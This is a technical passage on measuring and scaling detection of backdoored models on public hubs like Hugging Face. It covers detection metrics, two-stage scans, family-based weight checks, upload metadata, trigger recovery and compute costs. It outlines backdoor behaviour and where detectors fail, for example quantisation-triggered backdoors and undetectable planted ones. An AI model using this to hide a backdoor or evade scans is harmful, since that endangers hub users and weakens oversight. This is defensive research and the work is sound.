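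**False alarms per million models** are easy to understand and hardly depend on prevalence, but they have to be reported with a TPR. At a threshold that catches 40% of backdoored models, the specialist raises 100 false alarms per million models and the generalist 24,000. At a threshold that catches 90%, the specialist raises about 83,000 and the generalist 54,000. A hub can multiply these rates by the number of models it scans. With 2,500 uploads a day, 100 false alarms per million means one every four days.

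**Recall weighted by downloads** is the share of downloads of backdoored models that went to models the detector flagged. It measures how many uses a scan might have prevented, but a single popular model can dominate it. Suppose one of the 30 backdoored models has 10,000 downloads and the others have 100 each. If the specialist finds 12 models including the popular one, its weighted recall is 86%. If it finds 12 others and misses the popular one, its weighted recall is 9%. If a detector is equally likely to flag popular and unpopular backdoored models, its expected weighted recall equals its ordinary TPR, which at an FPR of 0.01% is 40% for the specialist and 0.17% for the generalist.

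Benchmark models have no natural download counts, but researchers could weight each type of model by its share of hub downloads, although the hub's counts are unreliable.

### Expected cost and the H-measure

If we know roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, we can compare detectors by a weighted total of their errors. In the table, each false alarm counts as 1, and each miss counts as the number of false alarms it is as bad as. We assume 3 million models, 30 of them backdoored, and set each detector's threshold to minimize its total.

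| Cost of a miss | Cost with no scan | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 18,300 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 180,300 | 180,000 |
| 15,000 | 450,000 | 270,300 | 180,000 |

In the first row, the specialist raises 300 false alarms and misses 18 backdoors. The generalist's best threshold flags nothing, because its alarms would do more harm than they prevented. The two detectors are about equal when a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the generalist is better at higher ratios.

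A cost curve shows this comparison for every combination of prevalence and costs. With *A* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss, the horizontal axis is

*pM* / (*pM* + (1 − *p*)*A*)

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of what it would be if the detector got every model wrong. The first row of the table is at about 1% on the horizontal axis and the second at about 9%. Readers can find their own case on the horizontal axis and see which detector has the lower expected cost there. But cost curves are less familiar than ROC curves, and on a linear scale most of a hub's plausible cases would be crowded together at the left edge.

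The H-measure reduces all this to one number. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call AUC incoherent. AUC is equivalent to averaging a detector's performance over a range of relative weights for misses and false alarms, but that range depends on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUC therefore weights their errors differently, although the harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on the problem and not on the detector. The H-measure uses the same distribution of weights for every detector, averages the lowest loss that each can achieve, and rescales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

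The result still depends on the distribution. The original default treats the two errors symmetrically, and on a balanced test set it gives the specialist 0.85 and the generalist 0.90. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later proposed another default for rare positives, which gives the specialist 0.023 and the generalist 0.00025 at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000.

Even this default does not suit a hub very well. Its distribution peaks where a miss is about 100,000 times as costly as a false alarm, but is so wide that half its weight is on ratios below 2.4. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the measure's assumptions about costs arbitrary. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that no distribution can suit every problem, and advise researchers to report a second result using a distribution they choose themselves. That second result would be more useful for a hub.

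### Calibration at the hub's prevalence

Deciding by cost requires a probability that each model has a backdoor, so a detector's probabilities should be accurate after the correction for prevalence. The correct probability is 3.8% for the 312 models in the specialist's top group and 0.017% for the 180,000 models that the generalist flags when it catches every backdoor. Reviewers would have to investigate many models in each group to check such figures.

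*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold where the decision changes. If the prevalence is uncertain, they should be accurate over the corresponding range of thresholds. The paper proposes a version of cross-entropy that averages over a plausible range of prevalences, which would suit a hub better than TrojAI's original metric. But calibration alone is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness, since a program that reported the prevalence for every model would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

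### Different users need different metrics

Someone developing a new method doesn't know who will use it or how much harm its errors will do, so AUC is a reasonable way to compare versions. AUC also uses every pair of one backdoored and one clean model, which makes it more stable than the TPR at a low FPR when there are only a few hundred test models. Developers should still look at the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, because an improvement in AUC may come entirely from FPRs too high for any hub to use.

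A hub's operator should first measure how many backdoors reviewers would find in the time they have, and how many false alarms there would be per million models. For popular models, recall weighted by downloads is also useful.

A single buyer should compare expected costs. The company in the previous section faced a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and a miss cost it 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. Its expected cost is equivalent to 0.06 false alarms with the generalist and 0.10 with the specialist, or 29 and 48 minutes at eight hours per false alarm. The company should choose the generalist, while a hub with capacity for 1,000 reviews should choose the specialist. For the company, even the TPR at an FPR of 5% is useful.

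### What a detector paper should report

A paper can serve all these users if it includes the following:

- The number of backdoored and clean models in the test, how many base models they came from, and how the researchers trained them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the threshold for Qwen models depends on one clean model.
- The threshold, and which models the researchers used to choose it.
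- The number of backdoored and clean models flagged at that threshold, with 95% confidence intervals for the TPR and FPR. If there were no false alarms, the upper bound on the FPR is essential.
- The AUC, the ROC curve with FPR on a logarithmic scale, and the TPR at the lowest FPR that the number of clean models can support.
- Precision at several stated prevalences, calculated from both the measured FPR and its upper bound. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for deepfake defences.
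- The share of models for which the detector gave no result, and the time it took per model. *Beyond F1* (2026) describes a file scanner with a perfect F1 score on the 67 groups of test files it judged, but it reached no verdict on another 68.
- The score and true label of every test model, so that readers can calculate any other metric for their own prevalence and costs.

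## How could a hub be scanned so that the alarms are worth reviewing?

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 and an FPR of 1% flags 1,200 clean models for every backdoored one. But a hub can use more than one score or detector before it acts.

### A cheap test, then an expensive one

Suppose a fast detector with a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1% scans 3 million models, 30 of them backdoored. It flags 25 of the backdoored models and 30,000 clean ones. A slower detector with the same error rates then scans only the flagged models. If the two detectors' errors are independent, 21 backdoored models and 300 false alarms remain.

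Running a slower detector on only the models that the first detector flags, which are 1% of the hub, cuts the false alarms to 300 and raises precision from 0.083% to 6.4%. Raising the first detector's threshold could also cut the false alarms to 300, but it would then find only 10 backdoored models.

Reese and colleagues suggest combining fast, less accurate methods with slower, accurate ones, because lowering the false positive rate often takes complex algorithms that are too slow to use everywhere. Their example is about screening the inputs to one model rather than the models on a hub, but the same reasoning applies.

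The gain depends on whether the two detectors' false alarms are independent. A clean model that the first detector wrongly flagged may be more likely than other clean models to be wrongly flagged by the second. The table shows how this affects the result if the second detector still catches 83% of the backdoored models it scans.

| Chance that a clean model flagged by the first test is flagged by the second | False alarms | Precision |
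|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 300 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 0.68% |
| 50% | 15,000 | 0.14% |
| 100% | 30,000 | 0.07% |

In the last row, the second test makes the result slightly worse, because it misses some backdoors and removes no false alarms.

A small group of difficult models can undo most of the gain. Suppose each detector flags half of the most difficult 1% of clean models and 0.5% of the rest. Each has an overall FPR of about 1%, and their mistakes are independent within each group. But both detectors flag about 7,600 of the same clean models instead of 300. TrojAI's results suggest that such a group exists, since about 7% of clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors.

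Reese and colleagues also found that, in the first nine rounds, the average correlation between pairs of detectors' scores was 0.68 to 0.87. Much of this correlation could arise without shared mistakes, because accurate detectors agree whenever both are right. For example, if two detectors give yes-or-no verdicts and each is right 90% of the time on a balanced test set, their correlation is 0.64 even when their mistakes are independent.

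A hub could also use an ensemble, which combines several detectors' scores into one. The TrojAI test team's first ensembles did poorly on new models. In one question-answering round, an ensemble had a cross-entropy loss of 0.334 on the test set but 0.701 on the secret holdout set, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The best single detector had a loss of 0.399 on the holdout set. The testers think the ensembles were overfitted, and that detectors with similar errors may have made this worse.

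A second attempt, using collections of decision trees, went better. In an image-classification round, an ensemble of 17 detectors from three teams had a holdout loss of 0.148, while the best ensemble from a single team had 0.233. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17, with a loss of 0.149. In a sentiment-classification round, the loss was 0.203 for two teams combined and 0.280 for the better team alone. Different teams' detectors therefore seem to differ enough in their mistakes to be worth combining, although average loss doesn't show how many clean models they would all flag at a strict threshold.

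The second test is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of evidence. Liu and Zhang's adapter scanner could be the first stage. At an FPR of 11%, it produces far too many alarms for reviewers, but it ranks the words most likely to be triggers. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, part of the real trigger was among the top five candidates. A second test would only need to generate images with those five, instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Liu and Zhang found that most fragments of a trigger, and many similar words, also set off the backdoor, so a candidate may work even if it isn't the exact trigger.

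### Popular models first

A hub could scan only the 1.5% of repositories that receive nearly all downloads (about 44,000). At an FPR of 1%, a detector would raise about 440 false alarms on them. At eight hours each, reviewing these would take about 3,500 hours, compared with 240,000 hours for the whole hub. If an alarm required two independent tests to flag the same repository, each with a 1% FPR, about four false alarms would remain.

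However, scanning fewer models does not by itself raise precision, the share of alarms that are real. If popular models are backdoored as often as others, precision stays the same, and 44,000 popular models contain 0.44 backdoored models on average, with zero the most likely number. But each real alarm protects many more people, and reviewers can finish the work.

The rest of the hub would still contain 29 or 30 of the 30 backdoored models. Few people download them, but an attacker targeting one company needs only one download. New models also start with no downloads and can spread within hours.

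A hub could therefore scan each model when its downloads pass some limit, and again whenever its weights change. By the company's mid-year count, about 426,000 of Hugging Face's models (14.4%) had at least 200 lifetime downloads. Scanning these would produce about 4,300 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, or about 43 if the hub flagged only models that failed two independent tests, each with that FPR.

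### Checking a family together

Many models are derivatives of a few well-known ones. A hub can examine a base model thoroughly once, then look at what each derivative changed.

Subtracting the base model's weights is not enough. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores each token by how strongly the weight changes act on it. When two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model were scored this way, their scores had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify whatever the base model already emphasises. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes of the same base:

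*z* = (token's score − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The token with the highest *z* is the candidate trigger. It was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method needs five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model for each base. The remaining preparation takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the hub can reuse it for every derivative. For 1,000 base models, this preparation would take less than 250 hours, not counting the work of making or finding the clean fine-tunes.

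Even a clean model has a highest-ranked token, so someone still has to test that token or set a threshold. The method may also not work on large models. The same paper cites an earlier weight-based approach whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for language-model adapters that also works without running the model. It reduces each adapter to 20 statistics and applies a logistic regression. It made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. But calibrating it takes 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, and a perfect record on 50 clean adapters is consistent with an FPR of 5.8%. In a family of 150,000 derivatives, that rate would mean almost 9,000 false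 alarms.

Many derivatives are only compressed copies, which a hub can check with less work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing models' safety guardrails, of which 8,164 were compressed copies and 3,471 were original models. If other families are similar, about two-thirds of their repositories may not need a full scan.

The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value, so no weight should change by more than half the gap between neighbouring values. If a copy's weights are all within that limit, the hub can apply the original's result to it, and one review can settle a whole group of alarms. The hub would also have to scan one quantised copy at each level of precision, because an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after quantisation.

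### Evidence from outside the weights

A hub knows who uploaded a model, when, and under what name. Such evidence can raise the odds of a backdoor before the scan.

Suppose 20% of backdoored models have a name that closely imitates a well-known publisher's, as PoisonGPT's did, but only one clean model in 1,000 does. Such a name makes the odds that a model is backdoored 200 times higher. If 30 of a hub's 3 million models are backdoored, 6 backdoored models and 3,000 clean ones would have such names. A detector with a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1%, run only on those models, would flag 5 of the 6 and raise 30 false alarms. One alarm in seven would be real, compared with one in 1,200 if the detector scanned the whole hub.

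These shares are invented, and most signs would be weaker. If 80% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones came from new accounts, a new account would multiply the odds by only four. A hub can multiply the two factors to get 800 only if the signs are independent, but new accounts may be more likely to use copied names.

A mismatch between a model and its description is a more specific signal. If a repository is described as a plain copy but its weights differ from the original's by more than rounding, somebody has changed the model without disclosing it. The reason may be harmless, such as the wrong base model being listed on the page, but a reviewer can ask the publisher. Comparing weights doesn't help with fine-tunes, whose weights are supposed to change. A confirmed attack is also a good reason to check the publisher's other models.

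A scan that relies on any of these signs will miss attackers who don't show it. In the example, 24 of the 30 backdoored models have ordinary names, and an attacker could easily choose such a name. Honest newcomers would also face more false alarms than established publishers.

### Requiring a working trigger

If a scanner recovers a trigger, anyone with the model can check it by running the same prompts with and without it. Suppose a phrase produces one particular harmful response on ten out of ten prompts, and the model otherwise gives that response 1% of the time. If the phrase had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 10²⁰, which is negligible even if the scanner tried 30 million phrases. The prompts have to be new, because the scanner chose the phrase for its effect on the prompts it searched with.

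Scanners that observe what a model does when it runs already work well for malicious code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scanner that ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which manual inspection confirmed were malicious. With no false alarms on almost 78,000 models, we can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.004%. That is much better evidence than anyone has for a weight scanner. But this kind of scanner cannot observe a backdoor's behaviour until the trigger appears.

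The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. For one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the scanner produced a phrase that barely resembled the real trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

The two earlier tests left 21 backdoored models and 300 clean ones, and we can then search these for triggers. Suppose the search finds a working trigger in 88% of the backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner did for fixed responses, and reports a false trigger in 1% of the clean ones. That leaves 18 real alarms and three false ones, a precision of 86%. The 1% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 21%, which would leave 62 false alarms and a precision of 23%.

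About 300 flagged models would remain without a demonstrated trigger, and two or three of them (about 1 in 120) would be backdoored. Accusing their publishers on those odds would be unfair, but the hub could scan these models again when better tools appear.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. During development, Tanveer's scanner raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text that attackers sometimes use to disguise commands. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly caused a false alarm in Microsoft's test. It made a model's answers more alike, but not harmful. A reviewer could probably dismiss both in minutes.

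A working trigger could still belong to a natural trojan, so it helps to test the trigger on the base model. If it works only on the derivative, the weakness arose in the later training, though possibly by accident.

Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean, because some backdoored models barely leak any trace of the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can strengthen these traces, so it may be useful for suspicious models on which a trigger search has failed. But under common cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

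### How much computing would a scan take?

The table uses published times of 3.4 seconds per adapter for TokenScanner, the fastest stage, and about 13 minutes per language model for BAIT, the slowest.

| Models scanned | At 3.4 seconds each | At 13 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hub (3 million) | 2,800 hours | 650,000 hours |
| Popular models (44,000) | 42 hours | 9,500 hours |
| Flagged by a first test (30,000) | 28 hours | 6,500 hours |
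| One day's uploads (2,500) | 2.4 hours | 540 hours |

Running the slow test on every model would occupy 100 machines for nine months. Running the fast test on every model and the slow one only on the 30,000 flagged models would take the same machines about four days. Scanning new uploads this way would take about eight hours of machine time a day.

The scan would actually take longer. TokenScanner's time excludes loading the model, which would add 8,300 hours if it took ten seconds per model. TokenScanner also works only on adapters for image generators. BAIT takes longer on models with large vocabularies, and in Microsoft's tests it sometimes failed to finish within 24 hours. If one in 100 of the 30,000 flagged models took a full day, those 300 would need 7,200 hours, more than the time planned for all the other flagged models.

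To scan the whole hub, Microsoft's scanner would have to generate 1.5 billion texts before testing any candidate triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues' method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model, so it would make sense only as the last step. But even the slow test on the 30,000 flagged models would take far less than the 240,000 hours people would spend reviewing them.

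### Protections that don't search for rare models

A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file came from that publisher and is unchanged. An intact, correctly signed file always passes, so checking 3 million signatures would cause almost no false alarms, however rare attacks are. Checking them would also reveal weights that somebody else had replaced, and a careful user would notice if a supposed EleutherAI model had another organisation's signature. But a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest publisher can do so unknowingly if its training data contained poisoned documents.

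Provenance records list a model's base, training data and later changes. Reese and colleagues recommend checking them, along with filtering inputs and monitoring models in use, because no single safeguard is enough. Publishers can lie in these records, but a hub can verify some of them. A hub could also make quantised copies of popular models itself, so that Qwen's users, for example, would not have to trust the more than 28,000 conversions made by strangers.

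Runtime monitoring looks for suspicious queries or answers while a model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for systems in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each token. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, the large model rejects more of the draft than usual. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal. But the monitor can miss the attack if the small model has learned the same backdoor. Some ordinary queries, mostly ones with short answers, also cause many rejections.

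Monitoring queries also has a base-rate problem. If 10 of a million daily queries contain a trigger, an FPR of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. But these can be much less disruptive than false alarms about whole models, because software can send a suspicious query to a different model without accusing a publisher or waiting for a reviewer.

Another option is to treat every model as if it might be backdoored. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, one method corrected the networks' internal activations as they ran. Attacks then succeeded on 7% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. This approach avoids having to decide which models are backdoored, but users of clean models also have to accept its drawbacks. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. A company can also limit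 the damage by requiring approval before a coding agent runs sensitive commands.

### What hubs do in 2026

Hub scans look for malicious code. In September 2025, Hugging Face was the only major hub with integrated scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Microsoft puts popular models first, offering malware scanning for "high-visibility models" on its Foundry platform. It recommends using its backdoor scanner as one part of a wider defence.

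Hubs also act on outside reports. When Ali and Case reported a model that gave an attacker control of the user's computer, Hugging Face removed it within two days. Ali and Case could show what the code did. Someone reporting a backdoor in a model's weights would need a working trigger to offer similar evidence.

As of early December 2026, no hub seems to have announced routine scans for backdoors in weights.
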